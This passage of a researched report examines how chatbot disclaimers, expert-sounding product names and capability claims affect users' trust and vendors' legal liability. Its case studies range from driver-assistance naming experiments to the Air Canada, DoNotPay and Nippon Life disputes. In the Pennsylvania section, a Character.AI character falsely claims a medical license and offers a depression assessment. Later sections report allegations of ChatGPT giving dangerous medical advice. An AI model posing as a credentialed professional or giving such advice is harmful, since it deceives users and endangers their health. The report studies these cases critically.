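Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in Sharma and colleagues' study, suggests a commercial motive for dropping disclaimers. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pataranutaporn says that without them people worry less about false medical advice and use the chatbots more. This is a conjecture, without usage figures to support it. Ibrahim and colleagues' results give it slight support, since explicit warnings made people a little less willing to return, but the students' response to the mental health notice is evidence against it.

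Vendors may also have thought disclaimers less necessary as their models improved. Among the models Sharma and colleagues tested on images, those with more accurate diagnoses included fewer disclaimers (correlation of −0.64). But newer models tend to be more accurate, so anything else that changed over the same years could produce the same correlation. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that models may produce fluent, engaging conversation at the expense of explicit disclaimers. Users' annoyance could contribute too, because someone who asks ten follow-up questions might have to read the same disclaimer ten times.

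Some warnings may have moved out of the model's answers. ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes appears on the screen around the conversation, so a count of disclaimers in the answers would miss it. Sharma and colleagues used developers' programming interfaces, where no such notice appears. Other limits are in vendors' policies, which don't warn patients who haven't read them. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits on medical questions, and that its usage policy requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted medical decisions.

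Sharma and colleagues could not tell which changes inside the companies caused the decline, or whether anyone intended it. A vendor could test Pataranutaporn's conjecture by showing disclaimers to a random half of new users and counting how many in each half came back.

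## Product names, expert labels and capability claims

A company may warn users below its chatbot's answers that the chatbot can make mistakes, but also call it an "AI nurse" and advertise a very low error rate. Researchers test the effects of such names and claims by keeping the system the same and changing only what they tell people about it before they use it.

### One chatbot, three descriptions

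In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) gave people the same mental health chatbot but told some that it was caring, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. Most of those told it was caring thought so after using it, and they rated its performance higher than people who believed it was manipulative. According to MIT News, the descriptions also changed how people talked to the chatbot.

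The negative description was much less persuasive. According to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023), only 24% of people told that the chatbot wanted to manipulate them into buying its service saw it as malicious. Pataranutaporn suggests that people are biased toward the positive and may want to judge an AI for themselves. A pleasant conversation with the chatbot would also have given participants a reason to doubt that it was malicious.

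These results concern impressions and conversation. They do not show whether people would follow more bad advice from a chatbot they believed to be caring.

### Help from an AI that does not exist

Some researchers test whether AI has a placebo effect, a benefit that comes from believing in a treatment rather than from the treatment itself. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes two online experiments with word puzzles. The researchers told some participants that an AI system would analyze their webcam image and adjust the difficulty of the puzzles to suit them, although no such system existed. These participants thought they had done better, but their error rate did not differ significantly from that of people who expected no help.

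von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tried the same thing with an ordinary office mouse. "AI washing" means exaggerating how much AI a product contains. In one condition, 28 students read that a predictive model would smooth and speed up their cursor movements. In another, they rested one hand on a fake sensor that supposedly adjusted the mouse to their heart rate and perspiration. The researchers even staged a small setup error to make the connection to the AI look real.

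The students expected to perform better with either kind of AI than without it. But their speed and accuracy at clicking on targets did not change significantly, and neither did their ratings of the workload or of how usable the mouse was. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. People are also so practiced at pointing with a mouse that believing they have AI help may not improve their performance much.

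Negative descriptions of an AI do not seem to lower these expectations much. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, told some participants that an AI would improve their performance at telling letters apart and others that it would make it worse. Both groups had high expectations, and both did somewhat better on average when they believed the AI was on, apparently because they gathered information faster. A second experiment confirmed that the negative description did not change expectations. If people already expect this much, a vendor's praise may add little, and a disclaimer has to overcome a strong belief.

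These studies measure how well people perform a task, not whether they accept advice. The closest result on advice is Leffrang and Mueller's finding, summarized by von Felten and colleagues, that calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed it. In a study by Langer and colleagues, people thought a system was more complex and competent when the researchers called it "AI" rather than a "computer". In some applications, however, the "AI" label made it seem less fair and less trustworthy.

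Nyalleng Moorosi, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argues that companies have marketed AI as so advanced that people doubt themselves when they disagree with it (Spichak, 2024, *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*). This is plausible, but Leffrang and Mueller's result does not support or refute it, because a one-word label in an experiment is a much weaker influence than years of advertising.

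### Calling a system an expert

Researchers worried about the word "expert" long before chatbots. Bobrow and colleagues wrote in 1986 that the term "expert system" was meant to imply both competence and narrow specialization, and that the competence often depended on the specialization. A buyer could easily notice only the claim of competence. People also expect a human expert to understand why a treatment works, which the medical program Mycin did not. Some developers preferred the term "knowledge-based system", which describes what a program contains without claiming expertise.

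The Digital Equipment Corporation staff who nearly canceled R1 had expected an "instant expert", but they knew how to configure a computer, so they could see R1's mistakes. A user who cannot recognize errors might keep the inflated expectation. The seller would be little help, because developers are unlikely to advertise a product's weaknesses, as Lehner and colleagues observed.

Experiments with current labels have not found that calling an AI a specialist makes people trust it more. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) asked 1,502 American adults to read health advice on subjects such as cholesterol and chest pain. The advice supposedly came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, which the researchers described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use.

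| Average rating | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Patient should follow the advice (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

The "AI nurse" did not differ significantly from ChatGPT on any of these ratings. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered more than whether the AI was a specialist. Advice that matched common sense scored 3.46 for credibility, compared with 3.12 for advice that was accurate but surprising.

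The comparison does not isolate the effect of the label, because ChatGPT is famous and the "AI nurse" was new to everyone. ChatGPT's reputation may have made up for its lack of a specialist title. A better test would give one unknown system both descriptions. The researchers removed anyone who could not say where the advice had come from, so inattention does not explain the lack of a difference.

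The specialist label may still appeal to some people. Those who were more skeptical of medicine, agreeing for example that home remedies are often better than a doctor's prescription, rated the "AI nurse" as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18), and ratings of ChatGPT showed no such pattern. If the correlation is real, the label is most persuasive to people who may be least inclined to check the advice with a doctor.

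Landrum and colleagues measured opinions about advice to somebody else, whereas *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports whether users accepted right and wrong answers. The researchers presented health chatbots under different identities to ASHAs, India's community health workers. On the clearer questions, the health workers overall accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Their score for calibrated trust, which is high when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, was 26.0%, compared with 81.4% when the chatbot was presented as coming from the health department.

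The health workers were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came under an official identity. But the researchers attribute the improvement to an interface that slowed the workers down, so the result does not show that an official name would help by itself. Naming a chatbot after the health workers made little or no difference, and they accepted 57.1% of its wrong answers.

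Labels had a similarly limited effect when the advice was financial. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), some people saw a label giving the true source, some saw a false label and some saw no label. Neither true nor false labels significantly changed the gap between people's intended reliance on expert-style advice and on AI-style advice.

Longer messages can change what people believe about a system without changing how often they follow it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people a video, less than five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video made people more likely to believe that the models had mental capacities such as intentions. In a second study, 604 people answered factual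 questions with help from Theta, the fictional model from Kim and colleagues' earlier work on explanations and sources. Every group agreed with Theta 74% to 77% of the time, including the group that saw no video.

The machine video had one effect on behavior. People who had seen it agreed with Theta 57.1% of the time when its answer contradicted itself, compared with an average of 62.3% across all groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that describing models as machines may keep users alert. Alertness would not have made people more accurate in this experiment, because half of the contradictory answers were right, but it would help with a real model if contradictions are a sign of error.

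### What the names of driver-assistance systems imply

The best evidence on product names comes from cars. Several manufacturers sell systems that control both speed and lane position but require the driver to supervise at all times, which engineers call Level 2 automation. In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about the names of five such systems. Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). The interviewers gave no brand or description, so differences in the answers should reflect the names alone.

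IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes a survey that asked people what would be safe to do while using driving systems with different names. About 800 people answered for each name. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, which included "Traffic Jam Assist" and "Super Cruise". Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

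The names misled people about which system allowed hands-free driving. Of the five systems, only Cadillac's Super Cruise did not warn drivers to put their hands back on the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were watching the road. Tesla's system had the name that most suggested hands-free driving, but Tesla's manual called it a "hands-on feature".

Tesla objected to Digital Trends that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of Autopilot. This fairly limits the result. Most respondents had never used such a system, so the survey measured what a name suggests to newcomers, not how owners drive.

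A later IIHS survey of regular users found a different order, with Super Cruise users the most likely to say that something they considered unsafe in ordinary driving became safe with the system on. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* suggests that design and marketing contributed, citing television commercials in which Super Cruise drivers clap along to a song. The systems' users also differed in age, sex or other ways that may have affected their answers. Among owners, a system's design and advertising may matter more than its name.

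### The same car under two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, report an on-road experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. It used one Cadillac with Super Cruise and 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Half of the drivers learned about the system under the name "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about it under the name "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it saved.

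Both versions included the same safety information and neither contained anything false, but they differed in emphasis. In the DriveAssist video, the driver kept her hands near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, she smiled with her hands behind her head, and the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. Some drivers learned from a booklet or a live demonstration instead, and these differed between versions in similar ways.

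After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly said they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. Yet the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the car would avoid a crash by itself in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking toward the lane. The system probably would not have done enough to prevent a crash in most of these situations. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone while driving. Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a highway.

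| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to vehicles at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so doing so was not misuse. The first row therefore shows greater confidence but not necessarily greater danger. A better test of danger was how quickly drivers took hold of the wheel when the system unexpectedly returned control to them. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% of drivers took more than five seconds to do so, compared with 6% in the DriveAssist group. But the researchers had planned to compare the groups at four seconds, where the difference was not significant (p = 0.22), and the experimenter in the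 passenger seat often told slow drivers to take over.

Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognize it as misleading, since 42% of AutonoDrive drivers thought the name overstated the system's abilities. The group averages cannot establish this, because those drivers may not have been the ones who overestimated the system. The experiment also cannot show how much the name mattered, because the pictures, wording and tone changed along with it.

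Driving the car did not correct the drivers' mistakes. In the DriveAssist group, the share who wrongly believed the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% before the drive to 62% after it. The highway had few situations that could have exposed the system's limits, so a smooth drive seems to have raised drivers' confidence in the system's abilities generally, including ones they had not seen tested.

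An earlier experiment by Beggiato and Krems, which Singer and Jenness describe, had a different outcome. Fifty-one people read about an adaptive cruise control system and then used it on three simulated drives. Some read an accurate description, some read one that left out the system's problems, and some read one that added problems it did not have. Those who had not been told about the problems started with high trust but ended with the lowest trust of the three groups, and everyone's beliefs about the system became more accurate. Like the staff who nearly canceled R1, these drivers could compare what they had been told with what the system did.

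### From driving to advice

People can know a general rule and still misjudge particular cases, and this result probably applies to advice systems too. Nearly all of the drivers knew they had to pay attention, just as most chatbot users probably know that chatbots make mistakes. But the drivers could know this without knowing which situations the car could handle.

A run of good experiences may have an even stronger effect with advice. A driver eventually sees the car fail to slow for a curve, but people often never learn that advice was wrong, so they could go on believing an exaggerated claim for years.

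Other findings from the driving studies apply less well to chatbot advice. Drivers can check what the car is doing by looking at the road, but patients may have nothing to check a chatbot's answer against. Driving errors also arise from inattention over seconds, while people reading advice usually have time to stop and think. The names differ too, since "Autopilot" suggests what the driver may stop doing and "AI nurse" suggests what the system knows. Researchers therefore cannot use the driving studies to predict how people respond to a professional title, and the experiments on advice have so far found smaller effects.

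### An error rate of less than 1 in 100,000

Vendors also make numerical claims. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold generative AI software that drafted summaries of patients' care inside hospital record systems, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit.

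Pieces had developed these measures itself (Troutman Pepper, 2024). A hallucination was incorrect or misleading output, but the advertised figures did not show what made one critical or severe, or what the 100,000 counted. The unit greatly affects the total. Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At exactly 1 per 100,000 summaries, about 54 would contain a severe hallucination. If the rate applied to individual statements and each summary had 50, the number would be about 2,700.

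Even with a clear definition, a hospital could hardly have confirmed the claim. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 summaries, it would have to review about 300,000 of them against patients' records without finding a single severe error:

summaries needed ≈ 3 / highest acceptable error rate = 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000

At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Disproving a gross exaggeration would take much less work. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a review of 3,000 summaries would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error. Finding one would be very unlikely if the advertised rate were true. But the hospital would still need to know which errors counted as severe.

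A clinician who believed such a figure would have good reason to check less. If one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, a one-minute check of each summary is worth the time only if catching that error saves more than 100,000 minutes, or about 1,700 hours. At one in 1,000, the threshold is about 17 hours. The company's other marketing also encouraged clinicians to check less. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes its promise that the product drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to."

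In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. He had alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have broken the state's consumer protection law. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Healthcare Dive reports that the agreement involved no financial settlement. The agreement did not establish the true rate.

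Under the agreement, Pieces has to disclose clearly what its measures mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. If it chose disclosure alone, hospitals would know what the company counted but would still need an audit to confirm that it counted correctly.

### A bold claim next to a disclaimer

The attorney general's office also said that Pieces would make sure hospital staff knew how far to rely on its products, according to Legal Newsline. Staff could then read a claim of a tiny error rate in one place and a caution in another. There seems to be no good experiment on how people respond to both, because researchers have not varied the claim and the disclaimer independently.

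The existing experiments vary either the promotional claims or the warnings and keep the other roughly constant. Singer and Jenness told every driver the system's limits and varied how strongly the materials promoted its abilities. Stronger promotion raised expectations despite the stated limits, but because every group was told the limits, the experiment cannot show whether stating them helped. Vicente and Matute did the reverse in their second and third experiments, where everyone read that AI can reduce human error and only some also read a warning. Their comparison of "20% wrong" with "80% correct" tested two wordings of the same fact and did not compare a promotional claim with a warning.

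The missing experiment, on whether a marketing claim changes a disclaimer's effect, would need four groups, one for each combination of a bold or neutral claim with or without a disclaimer. Suppose the disclaimer cuts the share of wrong advice people follow from 50% to 42% after a neutral claim, but only from 65% to 63% after a bold one. These invented figures would mean that the bold claim had canceled most of the disclaimer's benefit. A disclaimer could instead help more after a bold claim, because there would be more overconfidence to correct. The experiment would also have to include right advice, to show whether the disclaimer helps people judge advice or just makes them follow less of it.

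The timing of the two messages could also matter. A hospital usually sees the advertised error rate before it buys a system, while a nurse may see the disclaimer months later, after reading hundreds of good summaries. An experiment that showed both messages on one screen would give the disclaimer a better chance of reducing reliance than it has in practice.

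## The duties users expect and the duties the law imposes on vendors

Some vendors promote a system as an expert and also warn that its advice may be wrong. If a user loses money or becomes ill and sues, the user will cite the promotion and the vendor will cite the warning. How much weight each carries depends on the kind of legal claim, the kind of loss and who is suing.

### From an expert's title to an expert's duties

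A person who consults a doctor or a lawyer usually expects competence, care with the details of the case, honesty about what the professional does not know, and confidentiality. Courts and licensing boards enforce these expectations against human professionals. Calling a product an "AI nurse" or a "robot lawyer" encourages users to expect the same, although its vendor may have accepted none of these duties.

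At least one American court has treated it as a mistake for customers to trust a computer vendor as they would a professional. Kaner's *Computer Malpractice* quotes the 1992 decision, which came from a dispute between a hospital and a computer company. The court reasoned that clients trust professionals more than they trust other sellers because of licensing and professional codes, and that this trust is unwarranted when no such code binds the seller. The reasoning is less convincing if the seller encouraged the trust by using a professional's title.

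Evidence on what users expect is thin and mostly indirect. The experiments on names and labels measured how capable people thought a system was, not what they thought its vendor owed them. Landrum and colleagues' participants rated an "AI nurse" no more competent than ChatGPT, so a title may raise expectations less than critics fear. Students were more willing to use a mental health chatbot if they had read a promise to protect their privacy, which suggests they had not taken privacy for granted.

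The closest evidence on responsibility comes from investing. CPA Practice Advisor's *Forward-Looking Statements Still Mislead Investors, Despite Disclaimers* (2018) describes a follow-up to the experiment in which a legal disclaimer barely changed how investors valued a company. The researchers, Asay and Hales, asked 200 people to imagine they had bought more of the company's stock because of an optimistic press release and had then lost money. Half the releases included a disclaimer. Half the participants learned that managers had probably known the forecasts were false or misleading, and the rest learned that managers had believed them.

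Participants then rated how strongly they felt entitled to compensation, on a scale from 1 to 7. When managers had known the truth, the average was 4.35 without a disclaimer and 3.86 with one, so the disclaimer weakened but did not remove people's sense that the company was responsible. Asay and Hales contrast this with a 1995 American law that, as they describe it, frees managers from liability entirely if they add a cautionary disclaimer to such forecasts.

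A chatbot's mistake usually resembles the experiment's other condition, in which managers believed their forecasts, because the vendor does not know that a particular answer is false. Participants in that condition felt only mildly entitled to compensation, with or without a disclaimer. But a chatbot vendor may know roughly how often its system is wrong, which neither condition covers. The comparison is also imperfect because investors know that forecasts are uncertain, whereas a patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together expects an established fact.

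### Product or service, professional or layperson

Lawyers began to debate vendors' duties when expert systems reached the market. Cannataci (1989), in *Law, liability and expert systems*, distinguished systems for laypeople from systems for professionals, and linked this to the legal distinction between goods and services. Mykytyn, Mykytyn and Slinkman (1990), in *Expert Systems: A Question of Liability?*, warned that everyone involved could face claims, including the engineers who built a system, the specialists who supplied its knowledge and the people who used it. They thought courts might come to see such systems as bodies of knowledge and experience rather than simply as passive software.

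Four kinds of claim were at stake:

- **Negligence:** the injured person must show that the vendor failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.
- **Strict product liability:** the injured person must show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless.
- **Express warranty:** a vendor's specific statement about a product, even in an advertisement, can become a promise that the vendor breaks if the statement is untrue.
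- **Misrepresentation:** the vendor made a false statement about an important fact, and someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss.

Strict liability applied only to products, so injured users had a reason to argue that an expert system was a product. For software in general, Levy and Bell (1990) report in *Software Product Liability* that American courts were more likely to treat mass-marketed programs as goods and custom-built ones as services. Some courts looked at what the customer had paid for. In one case, $55,968 of the $59,828 paid was for labor and support, so the court treated the contract as one for services.

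Courts also disagreed about whether information could be a product. After an error in a navigational chart led to a fatal plane crash, one court held that the chart was a product because the publisher had mass-produced it and buyers used it without changing it. Another court refused to apply strict liability to a cookbook after an exotic ingredient in a recipe poisoned a reader. A chatbot's answers resemble the chart in that millions of people use them as they stand, but they resemble the recipe in that the harm comes from advice in words. Unlike either publisher, a chatbot produces a new text for each user.

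Mortimer (1989), in *Computer-Aided Medicine*, proposed strict liability for a mass-produced program that families use at home for diagnosis, since no doctor stands between the program and the patient. For a system tailored to one hospital, Mortimer preferred negligence, partly because a seller with one customer cannot spread the cost of defects over many buyers. If a doctor relied on a system improperly, the patient's claim against the doctor would also be for negligence.

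Under Mortimer's proposal, strict liability would cover manufacturing defects, but courts might require proof of negligence for design mistakes. Mortimer imagines a home system that recommends an antihistamine to someone with breathing symptoms without first asking about asthma. That looks like a design mistake, so the user might have to show that the company had been careless. This exception could matter greatly for chatbots, since most of a language model's errors also look like design mistakes that come from how the company built the model and not from a faulty copy.

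### Whose standard of care

Under negligence law, a vendor's conduct must meet a standard, and the choice of standard can decide the case. Kaner explains that an ordinary negligence claim holds the defendant to the standard of any reasonable person, while a malpractice claim holds them to that of a reasonable member of a profession. Professional standards are higher, and they are easier to prove because professions write many of them down.

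American courts mostly refused to recognize "computer malpractice". Programmers needed no license and had no disciplinary body, so judges did not regard them as a profession. In the 1990s, Kaner counted between one and five successful US cases, depending on the definition.

A vendor could still be held to the standards of the profession its program imitated. In 1985, the US Internal Revenue Service ruled that someone who wrote a program that did more than mechanical work on a tax return could count as a tax preparer and face penalties for negligence. Kaner thought that a company might likewise face a malpractice claim if it said its program provided medical or legal services and the program provided them incompetently. On this view, a vendor's marketing helps determine its duty, though Kaner had not yet seen a malpractice lawsuit of this kind.

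Levy and Bell argued that it may be unfair to hold a programmer who writes medical software to a doctor's standard, since the programmer usually relies on what doctors say and has no medical training. Programmers might also refuse such projects. The standard seems less unfair when a company has chosen to sell its product as a doctor, since it could avoid the higher standard by describing the product differently.

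Cannataci expected legislators to limit lawsuits to avoid discouraging the development of expert systems. By contrast, Alheit (1997), in *Issues of Civil Liability Arising from the Use of Expert Systems*, recommended strict liability for South Africa, following the European rules of the time, because standard contracts often excluded liability for users' losses and an ordinary user had almost no chance of proving negligence in a technical process inside a company.

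### What a disclaimer can exclude

Levy and Bell, who were advising vendors, considered disclaimers most useful against implied warranties, which are promises the law adds to a sale unless the contract excludes them. American courts generally upheld such disclaimers if a reasonable buyer should have noticed them and they were not oppressively one-sided.

Disclaimers were less reliable against promises the vendor had actually made. In one case, a court let the buyer of a computer system rely on statements in the vendor's letter, even though the contract contained a disclaimer and a clause limiting the agreement to its written terms. In another, a similar clause defeated a bottling company's claims of fraud and misrepresentation. Levy and Bell advised vendors to be careful about what they claimed.

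Whether a vendor can limit its liability also depends on the kind of loss. Under the code that governs sales in most American states, courts presume that a limit on damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is too unfair to enforce, but they don't presume this about limits on commercial losses. A disclaimer may therefore protect a vendor from a claim by a business that lost a contract but not from one by a patient who took the wrong dose. Contract terms also give vendors little protection from claims by injured people who never agreed to them.

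### An airline's chatbot

Disclaimers mattered less in the best-known chatbot case than later discussion suggests. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36. Air Canada then refused the refund because its policy excluded requests made after travel.

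In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

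The chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct policy. Even so, the tribunal found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. Air Canada could not explain why customers should have to check one against the other.

Blanchard and colleagues cite the Air Canada decision when they argue that disclosing the risk of errors gives an organization only limited protection. The decision is weak evidence because it mentions no warning that the chatbot could be wrong. Air Canada relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal rejected the defense as unproven. If the chatbot had told customers to confirm fares on the linked page, the airline would have had a better argument that Moffatt should have opened that page.

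### A "robot lawyer" and implied medical licenses

A regulator can act against a marketing claim before bad advice harms anyone. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of deceiving customers. It alleged that DoNotPay had neither tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to assess the quality of its legal features.

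DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC made its order final in February 2025. The company had to tell past subscribers about the limits of its legal services, and it may no longer claim that the service performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence. Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies also concerned what the company could claim about its system's accuracy.

The offense was the unsupported claim, so the FTC did not have to prove that anyone had lost a case because of the service. A notice that individual answers may be wrong would not necessarily have helped DoNotPay. A customer could read it and still believe the service was as good as a lawyer, because lawyers make mistakes too.

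California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from using words that imply that a licensed human professional is providing health care advice. The law covers advertising and the system's replies to users. It also extends California's existing restrictions on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI, and the boards that license health professionals can enforce it. A name like "AI nurse" is a harder case than a chatbot posing as a human nurse, because the name uses the professional title but also indicates that no human is involved.

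Pennsylvania is using an older law for a similar purpose. In May 2026, it sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI platform lets people create chatbot characters and talk to them. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched the platform for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as a doctor. When the investigator reported feeling sad, empty and tired, the character mentioned depression and offered an assessment. It also claimed to hold a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid license number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

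The state seeks an order to stop the conduct, and the statute does not require the state to show that anyone was harmed. Character.AI has displayed notices that its characters are not real people. These notices contradict a character's claim to be a doctor, but the user then has to weigh a general statement against a specific one with a license number. The case may also depend on how far the company is responsible for characters users create. There appears to be no ruling yet.

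### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's advice

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer is suing over advice that ChatGPT gave to a claimant, Graciela Dela Torre. She settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her that the settlement ruled this out. According to the insurer's complaint, quoted in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, ChatGPT then helped her draft a motion to reopen the case, followed by 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

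OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also argued that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself with ChatGPT's help.

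The users' agreement is a weak defense against Nippon Life, which was not a party to it. Levy and Bell warned that contract terms would not bind this kind of third party. The agreement could still help OpenAI show that it never presented ChatGPT as a lawyer.

Air Canada in effect treated its chatbot as a separate entity responsible for its own answers, while OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not the kind of thing that can practice law. These descriptions are almost opposite, but either would relieve the company of responsibility. If the Illinois court follows the Canadian tribunal and treats the chatbot as part of the company's service, it will have to ask whether OpenAI itself gave legal advice.

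Kaner describes a 1995 South Carolina decision about a woman who was not a lawyer and used a computer program to help clients complete legal forms. The court held that selling software that prints blank forms is not practicing law, but that advising people on how to prepare documents for court is. ChatGPT's alleged help to Dela Torre seems closer to advice than to a blank form, although the South Carolina defendant was a person who dealt with clients directly. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the line depends on what a company builds its system to do, not on disclaimers.

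The outcome may depend on which statute Nippon Life chose. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, explains that Illinois has a 1917 statute that forbids corporations to provide legal services and seems to fit the case well, but Nippon Life relied on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending in October 2026, so it has not yet established anything about disclaimers.

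Other lawsuits come from users or their families, to whom OpenAI's terms are more directly relevant:

- A Florida man accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, in a case that CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports.
- Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT's advice on treating a man's mental health problems broke California law, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.
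- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

These are allegations, and OpenAI may dispute both the facts and the cause of the harm. But they concern health and life, where American law gives sellers of consumer goods the least room to limit their liability.

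At least eight states are also suing OpenAI, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws, and Iowa's allegations include dangerous medical advice, according to Japan Today's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*. When Nippon Life sued, New York legislators were considering a bill that would ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

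### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has settled part of the 1989 debate with its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The old rules continue to cover earlier products. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

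An injured person does not have to prove that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, instructions and foreseeable uses. A company that presents its chatbot as a nurse could therefore have to meet a higher standard than one that presents the same chatbot as a writing aid. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a survey of users' actual expectations would not decide a case.

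Disclaimers have limited force under the directive. According to its preamble, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and one of its articles bars vendors from excluding or limiting their liability by contract. A warning could still matter if a user ignored it, because courts may reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault.

The directive also addresses Alheit's concern about proof. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect once the injured person shows that it is likely.

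It is less clear whether a wrong answer from a chatbot is a defect. The preamble states that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is information of the same kind, as a vendor may argue, or whether a wrong answer results from defective software, as a user can reply.

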